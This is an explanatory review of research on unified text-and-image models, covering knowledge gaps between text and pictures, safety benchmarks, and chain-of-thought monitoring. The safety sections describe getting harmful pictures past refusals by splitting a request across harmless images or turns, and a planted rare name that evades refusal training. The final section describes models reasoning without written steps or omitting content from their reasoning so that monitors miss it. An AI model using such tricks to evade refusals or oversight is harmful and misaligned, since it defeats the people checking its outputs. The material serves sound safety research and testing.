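Researchers asked ChatGPT-5 to draw the posters of nine well-known films and, in separate conversations, to describe the same posters. The model had no access to the originals, and the researchers checked that it didn't search the web. Claude Opus 4.1 turned each poster into a list of requirements, such as "Harry Potter should be holding the Sword of Gryffindor", and graded the picture and the description against the same list. The researchers repeated the grading three times and checked the lists by hand.

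On average, the descriptions failed about 45% of the requirements and the pictures about 6%. About three-quarters of the errors in the descriptions were invented details rather than omissions, even though the prompt asked the model to mention only what was on the poster. For the second Harry Potter film, the description gave Harry a wand instead of a sword and added Dumbledore, Snape, Draco Malfoy and a phoenix, none of whom appear on the poster. The drawn posters contained no invented characters or objects.

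One part of the grading favours the pictures. The lists include things that should not appear, such as "Snape should NOT be present", which the researchers took from mistakes the model had already made. Only the descriptions contained such invented details, so they were bound to fail nearly all of these items. But removing the items hardly changes the comparison. In the one grading run for which Aerni and colleagues give full counts, 122 requirements remain, of which the descriptions failed 43 (35%) and the pictures failed 6 (5%).

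The result covers only ChatGPT and posters it had memorised well. The researchers left out Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and Grok because neither could reproduce any of the posters. When ChatGPT produced several pictures, the researchers kept the most accurate one, though they say the differences were usually minor.

A plausible explanation is that web pages in the training data often show a film's title next to its poster but rarely describe the poster in detail. The training data also includes a lot of text about the characters, so the model can easily write a convincing description of a poster that doesn't exist. Aerni and colleagues compare the failure with the reversal curse, in which a language model that learns "A is B" often can't answer questions that start from B. Asking ChatGPT to visualise the poster before describing it did not solve the problem.

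### Whether separate networks explain the result

One objection is that ChatGPT may use separate networks to write and draw, and that these networks memorised different things. Aerni and colleagues reply that GPT-5 can edit pictures accurately over several messages, which they think requires a shared representation of text and images. This isn't very convincing, because a chatbot could get similar results by passing the earlier picture to a separate image editor.

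Their experiments on open models answer the objection much better. They used Janus-Pro and Harmon, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that generates images by filling in masked parts. They made 600 portraits of invented people, one for every combination of four eye colours, six hair colours, five hairstyles and five accessories, and gave each person a name. Then they trained the models to draw each person from the name, changing only the weights of the central language model. Anything the models learned about the faces was therefore in the same weights that produce their text.

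Both models learned to draw the faces with mostly correct features, but their accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the same features was only about a third as high, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. Open questions would probably have been harder.

Another experiment tested whether the models had memorised whole pictures. The researchers invented a word for each of several shapes, colours, patterns and positions, and trained the models on 672 of the 840 possible combinations. Both models could draw most of the unseen combinations, so they had learned what the individual words meant. But they couldn't reliably translate those words into English. Janus-Pro put the shape in the right place in about 97% of its pictures, yet chose the right meaning for the position words less often than chance.

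These experiments show that a network can store knowledge in its language weights and still be unable to express it in language. They don't show how often this happens after ordinary pretraining, where a model learns from text and pictures together. The models in these experiments were trained only to draw the new names, not to answer questions about them. The next section covers Aerni and colleagues' tests of what this means for safety training.

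### Asking the same question in words and in pictures

To measure the gap more broadly, Wang and colleagues wrote 646 questions that a model can answer in text or with an image. One item might ask "Who is he?" and also ask for an image of the same person. In the counting items, the model is shown, for example, three ducks and two birds and has to swap the numbers. The table shows some of the results. Its last column gives the share of questions we would expect a model to get right in both media if success in one were independent of success in the other.

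| Model and kind of question | Right in words | Right in pictures | Right in both | Expected in both if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL, world knowledge | 88.2% | 58.5% | 52.2% | 51.6% |
| BAGEL, instruction following | 59.2% | 75.7% | 46.4% | 44.8% |
| BAGEL, reasoning | 35.7% | 5.4% | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| UniWorld-V1, world knowledge | 93.3% | 92.7% | 87.8% | 86.5% |
| GPT-Image-1, reasoning | 73.0% | 56.1% | 51.0% | 40.9% |

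For the two open models, the last two columns are almost equal. BAGEL's ability to answer a question in words is a very weak predictor of whether it can answer the same question in a picture. GPT-Image-1 is more consistent on reasoning, although its scores may come from two separate products. Drawing has its own difficulties, which weaken any link between written and drawn answers. For example, a model may know who wrote a novel but be unable to draw the author's face.

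Wang and colleagues also combine the results into a gap score from 0 to 100, which is harder to interpret. On counting, Emu3.5 got 3% right in words and none in pictures, a difference of three percentage points, but its gap score is 93. Testers should look at the separate percentages instead. These also need some care, because the paper's table shows UniPic2 getting more reasoning questions right in both words and pictures than it got right in pictures overall, which is impossible.

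The same team then taught three models false associations, such as calling a microwave oven a rice cooker, through only one task, either understanding or generation. After training on understanding, BAGEL and OmniGen2 gave the new answer in words much more often, but their pictures hardly changed. Show-o, trained on generation, had the opposite result. This isn't surprising for OmniGen2, which has a separate image generator, but BAGEL and Show-o use one transformer for both tasks. The study used only about a hundred associations and held back a fifth of them for testing.

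Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Unified Generation and Understanding Models Maintain Semantic Equivalence*, had models answer 2,164 questions in text and then by generating an image of the written answer. As a control, they also gave the models the exact words of the correct answer to draw. BAGEL scored 77 out of 100 for correctness in text, 0.2 in images and 11 on the control. UniLIP, another unified model, scored 84, 0.3 and 4 on the same three measures.

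Jiang and colleagues conclude that poor drawing isn't the main cause, because a model's scores on the control, where it is given the answer to write, hardly correlate with its scores for drawn answers. But nearly every score is close to zero, so the weak correlation is little evidence. Most of these models couldn't write legibly even on the control, so the test mainly measures how legibly they write. Qwen-Image's scores are better evidence for the conclusion, since it scored 48 on the control but only 7 when it had to work out the answer itself.

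Niu and colleagues avoided the lettering problem by having models draw simple objects. In one prompt, the model must draw as many erasers as the result of 3 − 2. Every answer is below seven, so the model never has to draw many objects. In other prompts, it gets a chain of rules, such as "A" means 1 and 1 means a cat, and must draw the animal that "A" stands for. BAGEL's average score was 0.03 when it drew immediately and 0.51 when it wrote out its reasoning first. It could therefore solve many of the problems and draw the answers, but it rarely did both without writing out its reasoning.

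Further training can reduce the need for written reasoning. Niu and colleagues had BAGEL solve arithmetic prompts with written reasoning, kept 5,000 pictures that the model judged correct, and trained it on the prompts and pictures without the reasoning. Its score on one-step problems without written reasoning rose from 0.07 to 0.29. They also trained models on written facts about invented characters, then asked for pictures that depended on those facts. The models mostly failed, but written reasoning again helped considerably.

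### Using what a model learns from drawing

Two papers from October 2026 looked for ways to make drawing improve understanding. Li, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?*, tested the example of the building and its windows almost directly. They invented 350 facts in seven categories, such as the number on a person's football shirt or the shape of a badge, and used about 8,500 pictures to train three models to draw them. The prompts named the person or object but never gave the fact. They then asked the models for the fact in a text-only question.

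They also tried two kinds of extra training on half of the facts and tested the models on the other half. Text training used ordinary questions and answers. In mixed training, the model drew the object as part of its answer, looked at the drawing and then replied. Guessing would score about 16% on average.

| | BAGEL | GLM-Omni | SenseNova-U1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draws the fact correctly | 31% | 54% | 61% |
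| Answers in words, no extra practice | 9% | 15% | 20% |
| Answers in words after text practice | 15% | 13% | 28% |
| Answers in words after text and mixed practice | 17% | 27% | 29% |
| Draws first, then answers, after the same practice | 21% | 41% | 35% |

Without extra practice, very little knowledge passed from pictures to words. Li and colleagues call the transfer direct but uneven, but only SenseNova-U1 did better than guessing overall. Its clearest success was naming the larger of two countries on an invented map. It got 34 of 50 right, compared with the 25 expected from guessing. One result like that could be luck, since there were 21 combinations of model and category.

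The results after practice are much harder to explain by luck. SenseNova-U1 named the right badge shape for 84% of the held-back badges, compared with 20% for guessing. No text had given it those answers, so it must have learned them by drawing. Practice on other badges taught it to go from the stored picture to the word. Drawing during practice also seems to matter, because GLM-Omni's score fell from 27% to 14% when the researchers kept the mixed examples but removed the training loss on the pictures in them.

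SenseNova-U1 drew 88% of the shirt numbers and 78% of the book titles correctly, but after both kinds of practice it still couldn't answer any of the held-back questions about either. When it drew the shirt before answering, which is slower, it got 20% of the numbers right. This supports Aerni and colleagues' suggestion that models may need to draw what they remember to describe it.

In *What Generation Knows*, Ru, Lian and colleagues (2026) gave six models 2,084 pairs of pictures, with each pair differing in one small way, such as an object's colour or position. They compared how strongly the models' image features for reading and for drawing responded to each change. The drawing features tend to keep more detail. The researchers corrected for the amount of pixel change so that a larger response would reflect the meaning of the edit. The drawing features responded more strongly in all 24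 combinations of model and type of change. Scrambling the layout of the pictures reduced this advantage every time.

The researchers then added a module that compresses the drawing-side features into 256 tokens, from which the text layers can retrieve details. They tested it on three models and five benchmarks, comparing each model with a version fine-tuned on the same data without the module. The module improved all 15 scores, by an average of 3.6 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the model. BAGEL's score rose from 39.3% to 47.1% on VStar-Bench, which has questions about small details in pictures, and from 74.0% to 79.7% on MMVP, which tests whether a model can tell similar-looking pictures apart.

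This is good evidence that a unified model contains visual detail that it doesn't use when answering questions. It is weaker evidence that learning to draw improves understanding, because the module adds image features rather than drawing practice. An encoder that preserves fine detail might help just as much in a model that never draws. Access to the features also wasn't enough by itself, since BAGEL's MMVP score fell to 65.3% when Ru and colleagues trained the module only to predict the right answers. The gain appeared only after they also trained the model to prefer features from the right picture over features from another one, and added a penalty to preserve its original abilities.

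### Building a paired test

A builder can test whether knowledge passes between text and images by asking the model for the same fact in both. Inventing the facts, as Li and colleagues did, lets the tester know where the model learned them. Suppose a team invents 100 countries and gives each a flag with two, three, four or five stripes, each number equally often. The team trains the model to draw the flags from prompts that name the country but never mention the stripes. The table shows the requests for one country, Velmora, whose flag has three stripes. The last column gives made-up results for all 100 flags.

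| Request | What it tests | Right |
|---|---|---|
| "How many stripes does Velmora's flag have?" | Memory in words | 40 |
| "Draw Velmora's flag." | Memory in pictures | 70 |
| "Draw a flag with three stripes." | Whether the model can draw the answer | 96 |
| The correct flag, with "How many stripes does this flag have?" | Whether the model can read and state the answer | 94 |

The last two requests are controls. The model scores high on both, so its difficulty with the text question doesn't come from being unable to count stripes or write the number. If the model had failed the drawing control, the team would need a fact that is easier to draw.

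The team should also correct for guessing. If a model gets a share $s$ right and guessing gets $g$, the share it really knows is about

$$k=\frac{s-g}{1-g}$$

With four equally common answers, $g$ is 0.25, so the model can give the number of stripes without guessing for about 20% of the flags in words and 60% in pictures. The correction applies to pictures too, because a drawn flag may have the right number of stripes by chance. The model may guess three stripes more often than other numbers, so the team can check the guessing rate by asking about countries that were not in the training data.

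The totals don't show whether the model knows the same flags in both media. Suppose it gets 30 flags right in both, 40 only in pictures, 10 only in words and 20 in neither. If the two had nothing to do with each other, we would expect 28 to be right in both, so the model's drawings hardly help to predict which flags it can describe. With $b$ flags right only in pictures, $c$ right only in words and $n$ flags in all, the 95% margin on the difference between the two scores is about

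$$1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/n}}{n}$$

Here that is 13 percentage points, so a difference of 30 points is clearly real.

Next, the team should repeat the text question twice, once letting the model write out its reasoning before answering and once letting it draw the flag first. If drawing first raises the score from 40 to nearly 70, the model has the knowledge but can't retrieve it from the question alone. The team could then let the model draw before answering, or add examples that mix text and images to the training data. It should also run the test in reverse, using new flags described to the model only in text.

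A tester can also make the same requests of a commercial product, using real pictures that the product can draw well from memory. The tester should start a new conversation for each request and turn off web search. The results will show how often the product contradicts itself, but not why.

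## Testing whether refusals carry over from text to images

A model learns to refuse in much the same way as it learns facts, so a refusal may also work in one medium and fail in the other. Developers usually teach refusals by fine-tuning a language model on harmful written requests paired with written refusals. If the model also learns to generate images, it may still draw things it refuses to write about.

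### How separate tests can miss a failure

A model can pass one test that asks it harmful questions and another that prompts it for harmful images, yet still fail when a request combines several inputs. For example, a user could supply a photo of a private citizen and a picture of police leading someone away, then ask the model to put the citizen in the second picture. Both pictures are harmless and the request contains no alarming words, but the result is a fake photo of an arrest. Neither test would catch this failure, because neither includes input pictures.

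Harm can also build up over several edits. Each request may be an ordinary change to the previous picture, so a check of only the latest request will pass every one, even if the model would have refused to draw the final picture from a full description. Most tests of image generators use one prompt per picture, so they don't cover this case.

Dedicated image editors also face combined inputs and repeated edits, but only a system that generates both text and images can refuse a request in text and then fulfil it as an image. Testing text and images separately easily misses this failure, because testers tend to look for different harms in each, such as dangerous instructions in text and gore in images. But an image can contain writing, so it can include much of what a written answer would.

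### One intended harm, several kinds of request

*UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, March 2026) is the broadest test of these combinations of input and output, with 6,802 requests covering seven of them. The researchers wrote 781 descriptions of harmful pictures and turned each into four requests: a written prompt, an edit of one picture, a combination of two pictures, and a four-turn conversation. They also wrote 1,226 descriptions of harmful texts and turned each into three requests: a written prompt, a picture alone, and a picture with a written instruction. In the requests with several parts, each part was meant to look harmless by itself.

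Three AI models judged every output. The attack success rate is the share of requests that end in a harmful output, averaged over the categories of harm. The table shows this rate, in percent, for two commercial systems and two open models.

| Request | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 | BAGEL | OmniGen2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture from a written prompt | 26.4 | 44.0 | 66.8 | 55.8 |
| Picture from an edit | 29.0 | 51.6 | 55.0 | 44.9 |
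| Picture from two pictures | 34.8 | 43.5 | – | 26.1 |
| Picture after four turns | 31.3 | 53.9 | 60.2 | 17.4 |
| Text from a written request | 6.2 | 36.4 | 54.5 | 44.3 |
| Text from a picture | 5.5 | 26.5 | 46.1 | 32.8 |
| Text from a picture and an instruction | 12.7 | 36.0 | 42.0 | 34.6 |

GPT-5 has the widest gap between media, with harmful output rates of 26% to 35% for pictures and 6% to 13% for text. The three judges disagreed about the exact rates. On plain written requests, one found 2% of GPT-5's answers harmful and another found 12%, but all three found far more harm in its pictures than in its text.

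It is unclear how much of this gap comes from the medium, because the four picture tasks share one set of intended harms and the three text tasks share another. The picture set includes unauthorised use of copyrighted characters, and non-graphic scenes of one person threatening another, which a company might choose to allow. The text set includes malicious code and scams, which developers have trained language models to refuse for years.

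Comparisons among the four picture tasks are fairer because each task leads the model towards the same picture. Splitting the request between two pictures raised GPT-5's rate from 26.4% to 34.8%. Spreading it over four turns raised Gemini's rate from 44.0% to 53.9%, but combining two pictures made no difference for Gemini. Splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking parts can therefore get more harm past these systems, though plain written prompts already succeeded quite often.

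### When a low rate means a weak model

OmniGen2 shows the opposite pattern, with a rate that drops from 55.8% for written prompts to 17.4% for four-turn conversations. Lee and colleagues suspect that open models often fail to follow the more complex requests and draw something arbitrary, which is usually harmless.

*The Side Effects of Being Smart* (2026) supports this explanation with different requests, which contained several pictures and asked for written answers. The paper sorts the safe answers by why they were safe. For LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, 47% of safe answers came from misunderstanding the request and 4% were refusals. For GPT-4o, 5% came from misunderstanding and 43% were refusals.

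A tester can allow for this by pairing each harmful request with a harmless one that is equally hard to carry out. Suppose OmniGen2 completed only 30% of the harmless four-turn conversations (an invented figure). A harmful rate of 17.4% would then be more than half the harmless completion rate, and would not be evidence of caution.

### What else limits the UniSAFE results

Gemini 2.5 Flash Image generated Gemini's pictures, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote its text. The gap between its text and image results may therefore reflect a difference between two models, and the same may be true of GPT-5. Google and OpenAI have since released several newer models.

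Neither GPT-5 nor Gemini ever wrote a refusal to a picture request. All the refusals counted for pictures were blocks by the surrounding system, which returned an error or nothing. We therefore can't tell from these refusal rates whether the image models had learned to refuse. For text requests, most of GPT-5's refusals came from the model itself, while most of Gemini's were blocks.

Lee and colleagues also tested whether each model could recognise its own harmful outputs. Most models agreed with the judges about 60% of the time, which is poor for a yes-or-no question. This suggests that models often fail to recognise harmful images they have generated.

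The paper's claim that more capable models are less safe has little support, because it rests on four open models. For pictures, the paper reports a correlation of 0.53 between GenEval scores and attack success rates. With only four models, two unrelated measures would show a correlation at least that strong 47% of the time. The reported figure also seems to come from written prompts alone, and the average attack success rates for pictures printed beside the GenEval scores give a correlation of −0.28. For text, the paper reports a correlation of 0.96 between MMMU scores and attack success rates, and the printed figures give 0.90. This correlation is stronger, but it would also appear if weaker models misunderstood harmful requests.

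The paper is also inconsistent about the number of models, giving 15 in some places and 14 in others. The results have 15 rows. The figure of 14 probably comes from counting Qwen-Image and Qwen2.5-VL as one model, since Qwen-Image supplied the pictures and Qwen2.5-VL supplied the text.

### Refusals mostly follow the words

In ordinary photo editing, the input picture has little effect on whether some systems refuse. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) paired each of 660 pictures, half of them unsafe, with the same nine instructions. Three instructions were neutral, such as improving the quality, three asked the system to hide or blur sensitive content, and three had a harmful purpose. Because every picture got the same instructions, any difference in refusal rates between safe and unsafe pictures must come from the pictures. The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Flash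 Image and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1-mini refused.

| Instruction | Gemini, safe picture | Gemini, unsafe picture | GPT, safe picture | GPT, unsafe picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 10.6% | 24.2% | 6.8% | 22.4% |
| Hide sensitive content | 11.2% | 20.2% | 7.2% | 20.5% |
| Harmful | 86.9% | 87.3% | 81.5% | 81.7% |

The picture made almost no difference when the instruction was harmful. With neutral instructions, both systems allowed more than three-quarters of the edits to unsafe pictures. Yang and colleagues count this as a weakness but admit this is debatable, and a newspaper might well have good reason to brighten a violent photo. The refusals in the second row are harder to defend, because both systems rejected about a fifth of the requests to hide sensitive content in unsafe pictures, which would have reduced the harm.

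In tests, the downloadable version of Alibaba's image editor refused nothing, while the hosted version, which is based on it, blocked 12% of neutral edits to unsafe pictures. Those blocks presumably came from the hosting service rather than the model.

Unified models share this weakness with models that only read pictures, so learning to generate images didn't create it. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), nine of ten vision-language models refused fewer than 26% of requests that paired a harmful picture with a harmless question. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) gives a likely reason. Harmful examples that include pictures are hard to collect, so developers do little safety training with them, and the models mostly inherit their refusals from the language model they are built on.

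### How many refusals survive

If unified models inherit their refusals, some may be lost when the models learn to generate images. In *Does Unification Come at a Cost?*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2026) introduced a benchmark called Uni-SafeBench to measure how many remain. It has 2,939 harmful requests across seven tasks: text generation, image generation, image editing and four kinds of question about pictures.

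A judging model checks each output for two types of safety. For contextual safety, it considers the output together with a summary of what the user wanted. "Open the panel and disconnect the red wire" is harmless as a sentence but dangerous if the user's photo shows high-voltage equipment. For intrinsic safety, it considers only the output, so a graphic picture of a wound fails even if the request was innocent. An output must pass both checks to count as safe. The judge agreed with human experts on about 94% of cases for each type of safety, but on only 80% for the intrinsic safety of edited pictures.

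The clearest results come from 630 harmful requests in plain text, because the researchers could compare unified models with the language models they were built from.

| Starting model | Model tested | Draws? | Safety training after its last big change? | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | The same model | No | Yes | 98.1% |
| | Show-o2 | Yes | No | 89.4% |
| | Tar-7B | Yes | No | 66.0% |
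| | BAGEL | Yes | No | 51.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | The same model | No | Yes | 96.5% |
| | Tar-1.5B | Yes | No | 87.6% |
| | Harmon | Yes | No | 79.7% |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Base | DeepSeek-VL-Chat | No | Yes | 97.8% |
| | DeepSeek-VL-Base | No | No | 64.8% |
| | Janus-Pro | Yes | No | 63.5% |

On requests that involved no images, BAGEL lost nearly half of its starting model's safe answers. Show-o2 started from the same model and lost only nine percentage points. Learning to generate images therefore doesn't have to destroy a model's refusals, and the details of the training seem to matter a great deal.

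These scores are for openly harmful requests. UniSAFE's written requests look like ordinary tasks, and on those Show-o2 gave harmful answers 54% of the time, about as often as BAGEL. Even Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model with working refusals, gave harmful answers 49% of the time in UniSAFE, compared with 1% in Uni-SafeBench. Differences between the judges may explain some of this, but a builder still needs openly harmful requests to test whether refusals have survived and disguised ones to test whether the model detects harm.

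### The first word of the answer

A model's first word strongly affects the rest of its answer. An answer that starts with "Sorry" will probably continue as a refusal, while one that starts with "Step" probably won't. Peng and colleagues therefore measured the probabilities three models assigned to the first token of their answers to the 630 text requests.

One of their measures is entropy, which describes how spread out the probabilities are:

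$$H=-\sum_{w}p(w)\log p(w)$$

Here $p(w)$ is the probability that the model's first token is $w$. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it rises as the probability spreads across more tokens. The refusal margin compares refusal tokens with the alternatives and is positive when the refusal tokens score higher.

| | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Tar-7B | BAGEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.10 | 0.54 | 2.88 |
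| Probability of the likeliest first token | 97% | 86% | 29% |
| Total probability of refusal tokens | 94% | 17% | 0.002% |
| Refusal margin | +7.5 | −6.4 | −11.9 |

Qwen almost always starts with a refusal token, Tar-7B usually doesn't, and BAGEL practically never does. This order matches their safety scores. Peng and colleagues suggest that training a model to produce more varied output weakens its tendency to start with a refusal.

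But the first token doesn't fully determine whether an answer is safe. BAGEL still answered half of the requests safely, so it must often decline in other words or write something harmless. Refusal tokens have 94% of Qwen's first-token probability, but the judge labelled only 27% of its answers as explicit refusals. Either the list of refusal tokens is broad, or the judge marked many refusals as merely harmless. Neither would affect the safety scores, because both labels count as safe.

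The analysis also describes what changed without explaining why. Any training that teaches a model to start answering straight away, such as training on thousands of solved maths problems, could make refusal tokens less likely in the same way.

### Why open models never refuse to draw

In Uni-SafeBench, none of the open models refused any request to draw or edit a picture. This is due more to the software around the models than to anything they learned about harmful requests. A model can refuse only if it has a chance to write text, and in most open models the user or the program chooses the image mode in advance. With Janus-Pro, for example, the program adds the marker that opens an image, so the model's first output is already part of the picture. Harmon's image generation method produces an image whatever the request.

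The scoring would have hidden refusals anyway. For pictures, the judge's instructions offered only "safe" and "unsafe" as answers.

BAGEL's pictures were still safe for 64% of harmful prompts, so many of those prompts must have led to harmless pictures without any refusal. Peng and colleagues note that BAGEL's good privacy score may only mean that it can't draw recognisable people. On image editing, the judge found harm in context in 12% of Tar-7B's results, 45% of Gemini's and 50% of BAGEL's, though Tar-7B's figure may be low because it edits images poorly.

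The picture scores also depend more on the judge than the text scores do. When the researchers replaced their 8-billion-parameter judge with a 235-billion-parameter one, the share of BAGEL's pictures judged harmful in context rose from 21% to 40%, while the share for its text answers rose from 46% to 49%. A builder comparing refusals in the two media should therefore have people check more of the pictures than of the texts.

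### A subject with two names

A unified model can refuse to draw if it can respond with either text or an image. As part of their work on modal aphasia, Aerni and colleagues trained Janus-Pro to choose between them, to test whether refusals taught in text would cover everything the model could draw.

The researchers picked a harmless subject to stand in for a forbidden one. First, they trained the model to draw this subject when a prompt used a very rare name for it. Then, acting as a developer who doesn't know about the rare name, they trained the model to refuse 110 requests that used the usual name or variations on it, and to accept 110 harmless requests.

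The models refused 89% of requests that used the usual name but only 24% of those that used the rare name, and they never refused a harmless request. The 24% is an average over three training runs. Two of the resulting models never refused requests that used the rare name, so the third must have refused about 72% of them. The developer in this story couldn't tell which kind of model they had, because they wouldn't know what to test.

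The refusal training also did not remove the models' ability to draw the subject. They still drew it in Janus-Pro's ordinary image mode, which skips the choice between words and pictures.

This shows that the failure can happen, but it's less clear that modal aphasia is the cause. A text-only model might also refuse a subject under one name and discuss it under another, especially after just 110 examples. Researchers could separate the two explanations by teaching one copy of the model the rare name through pictures and another through written definitions, then giving both the same refusal training. If only the copy that learned from pictures failed to refuse, the gap between the media would be the cause. Aerni and colleagues didn't make this comparison, and they planted the rare name themselves, so their result doesn't show how often such names exist in ordinary models.

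### Whether learning to draw is to blame

Peng and colleagues call the loss of safe answers "unification-induced safety degradation". In an appendix, they clarify that they mean the whole process of turning a language model into a unified one, including its new data, training objectives and architecture. They add that developers generally don't repeat the safety training afterwards. So the loss might come from learning to generate images, or from any long fine-tuning without safety examples.

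There is good evidence that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals by itself. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B, a text-only model with safety training, on harmless data. Attacks then succeeded 66.0% of the time when the data was maths problems and 46.4% when it was programming. Two methods that store earlier examples and reuse them during fine-tuning kept the rate below 2%, with little loss of skill. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) likewise treats the loss of refusals as a case of forgetting, in which new training overwrites old behaviour.

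The DeepSeek models in the table support the same conclusion. Peng and colleagues compare Janus-Pro, with 63.5% safe answers, to DeepSeek-VL-Chat, with 97.8%, and attribute the difference to unification. But Janus-Pro's developers started from a base model without safety training, so it had few refusals to lose. DeepSeek-VL-Base is the better comparison because it comes from the same base model, also had no safety training, and can read images but not generate them. It scored 64.8%, only 1.3 percentage points above Janus-Pro, so there is almost no sign that adding image generation made the model less safe.

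BLIP3-o's developers froze Qwen2.5-VL and trained a separate image generator on top of it. In UniSAFE, BLIP3-o's attack success rates for text were within about one percentage point of Qwen2.5-VL's on all three tasks, as we would expect from unchanged weights. Its rate was 61.6% for generating images from written prompts, compared with 47.7% for generating text from written prompts. Freezing the language model preserves whatever refusals it has in text, but does not train the image generator to refuse.

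Chameleon received safety training and gave safe answers to 99.8% of the harmful text requests, so a unified model can reliably refuse harmful text requests. Chameleon is a weak example, however, because the researchers had no access to its image generation and it answered only 24.5% of ordinary questions about pictures correctly.

However, Tar sometimes produced image tokens in response to text-only requests, which suggests that learning to generate images can interfere with generating text. Such interference might also help explain the differences among BAGEL, Tar-7B and Show-o2, but so might the many differences in their data and training methods. Forgetting seems more likely to be the main reason the models lost text refusals. Neither benchmark compares models that differ only in whether they learned to generate images, so it is unknown whether that learning also contributes.

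### A control experiment

A team could determine whether forgetting or learning to generate images weakens a model's refusals. They would start with one vision-language model that refuses well and give identical copies different further training. Every copy would get the same number of tokens and updates, with all the language weights free to change. The last two columns show invented percentages of safe answers to harmful text requests, first if forgetting is the cause and then if learning to generate images is.

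| Copy | Further training | If forgetting is to blame | If drawing is to blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 98 | 98 |
| B | Text | 68 | 96 |
| C | Text and reading pictures | 66 | 95 |
| D | Text, reading and drawing | 65 | 60 |
| E | As D, with some written refusals mixed in | 97 | 75 |

The difference between C and D measures the effect of learning to draw. Copy E tests whether rehearsing refusals is enough to protect them. With 630 requests, each score would have a 95% margin of error of about four percentage points, but Aerni and colleagues' training runs differed widely, which suggests that the team should train each copy at least three times. The team should also record how far the weights moved, because the extra loss of refusals in D could be ordinary forgetting if learning to draw changes the weights more than learning to read does.

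The team could use the same copies to test whether refusals carry over from text to images. Neither UniSAFE nor Uni-SafeBench measures this directly, because neither asks for the same harm in both media. Refusals might carry over, since *Do Models Share Safety Representations?* (2026) found that safety signals taken from text models also reduce harmful output in image generators. For this test, each copy must be able to choose between writing and drawing. The team would ask for the same 200 harms once in words and once as pictures, and add a harmless version of each request to check that the model can draw such things and doesn't refuse everything.

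Suppose copy E declines 180 of the 200 requests in words but draws 108 of those 180. Then 60% of its written refusals fail to carry over to images, even though it would score 90% on a text-only safety test. The team could train one more copy with refusals of drawing requests mixed in and see how far that share falls.

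## Monitoring a model that can reason and answer in pictures

Refusal tests cover only the requests a tester thought to try. Once a model is in use, developers also monitor it, partly by reading its written reasoning, or chain of thought. A model that is about to delete a user's files, for example, may write that down first. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend this monitoring in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* but warn that it misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile. A unified model can also put some of its reasoning steps into intermediate images, which a text-only monitor doesn't check.

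### The state of text monitoring

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) as how well we can tell what an AI system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Developers typically monitor a model by having another model check its actions and reasoning text. AISI warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several of the properties that make monitoring work are weakening. Some are weakening faster than AISI expected, according to the accompanying technical report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026).

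One of those properties is that models need to write out their steps to solve hard problems. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that take strong students about 40 minutes without writing any steps, while the earlier models reached only 6-minute problems. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures for how often this happens in ordinary use.

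In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang and colleagues found that lower perplexity and some architecture changes improve a model's ability to reason without written steps. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over what it writes. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expect monitoring to get harder as models improve.

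These findings concern written reasoning, so they may not hold for images. They do suggest checking whether a model needs its pictures at all. If it can solve a puzzle without drawing, a monitor may learn very little from its drawings.

### How a model reasons in pictures

Suppose a user uploads two photos of a room and asks how many chairs it contains. The first photo shows a chair, a desk, and a second chair beside a plant. The second photo, taken facing further right, shows the same plant and chair, then a lamp and another chair. The right answer is three, because the chair beside the plant appears in both photos. Adding up the chairs in the two photos would count that chair twice and give four.

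A unified model trained on such puzzles first draws a panorama of the whole room from the two photos, then writes its answer with the photos and the panorama available. If the panorama shows the plant and its chair once, there are three chairs to count. If it shows them twice and the model answers four, a person can see why from the panorama, provided the model really used it.

Chern, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking with Generated Images*, used intermediate images to make better final pictures. They trained two versions of Anole, a 7-billion-parameter token-sequence model. One draws the objects in a prompt separately and then combines them. The other draws a draft, writes a critique of it and draws again.

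| | Two objects | Counting | Position | GenEval overall | DPG-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anole | 0.38 | – | 0.04 | – | 58.3 |
| Version that draws objects separately | 0.57 | – | 0.11 | – | 68.4 |
| Version with critique, first draft | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.45 | 62.8 |
| Version with critique, final picture | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 67.1 |

The gain from 0.38 to 0.57 probably overstates the value of the intermediate images. The critique version scored 0.51 on its first drafts, so the extra training alone can help a lot. Comparing its drafts with its final pictures is fairer because the same model made both. But in the training examples, Anole drew the drafts and a stronger generator drew the revisions, so the model may have learned to draw better the second time regardless of the critique. Critique didn't help with counting.

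Chern and colleagues also strengthened the influence of the user's prompt during generation, so that mistakes in the long written reasoning would affect the picture less. This is sensible for image quality, but it makes the written critique a less reliable guide to what the model will draw.

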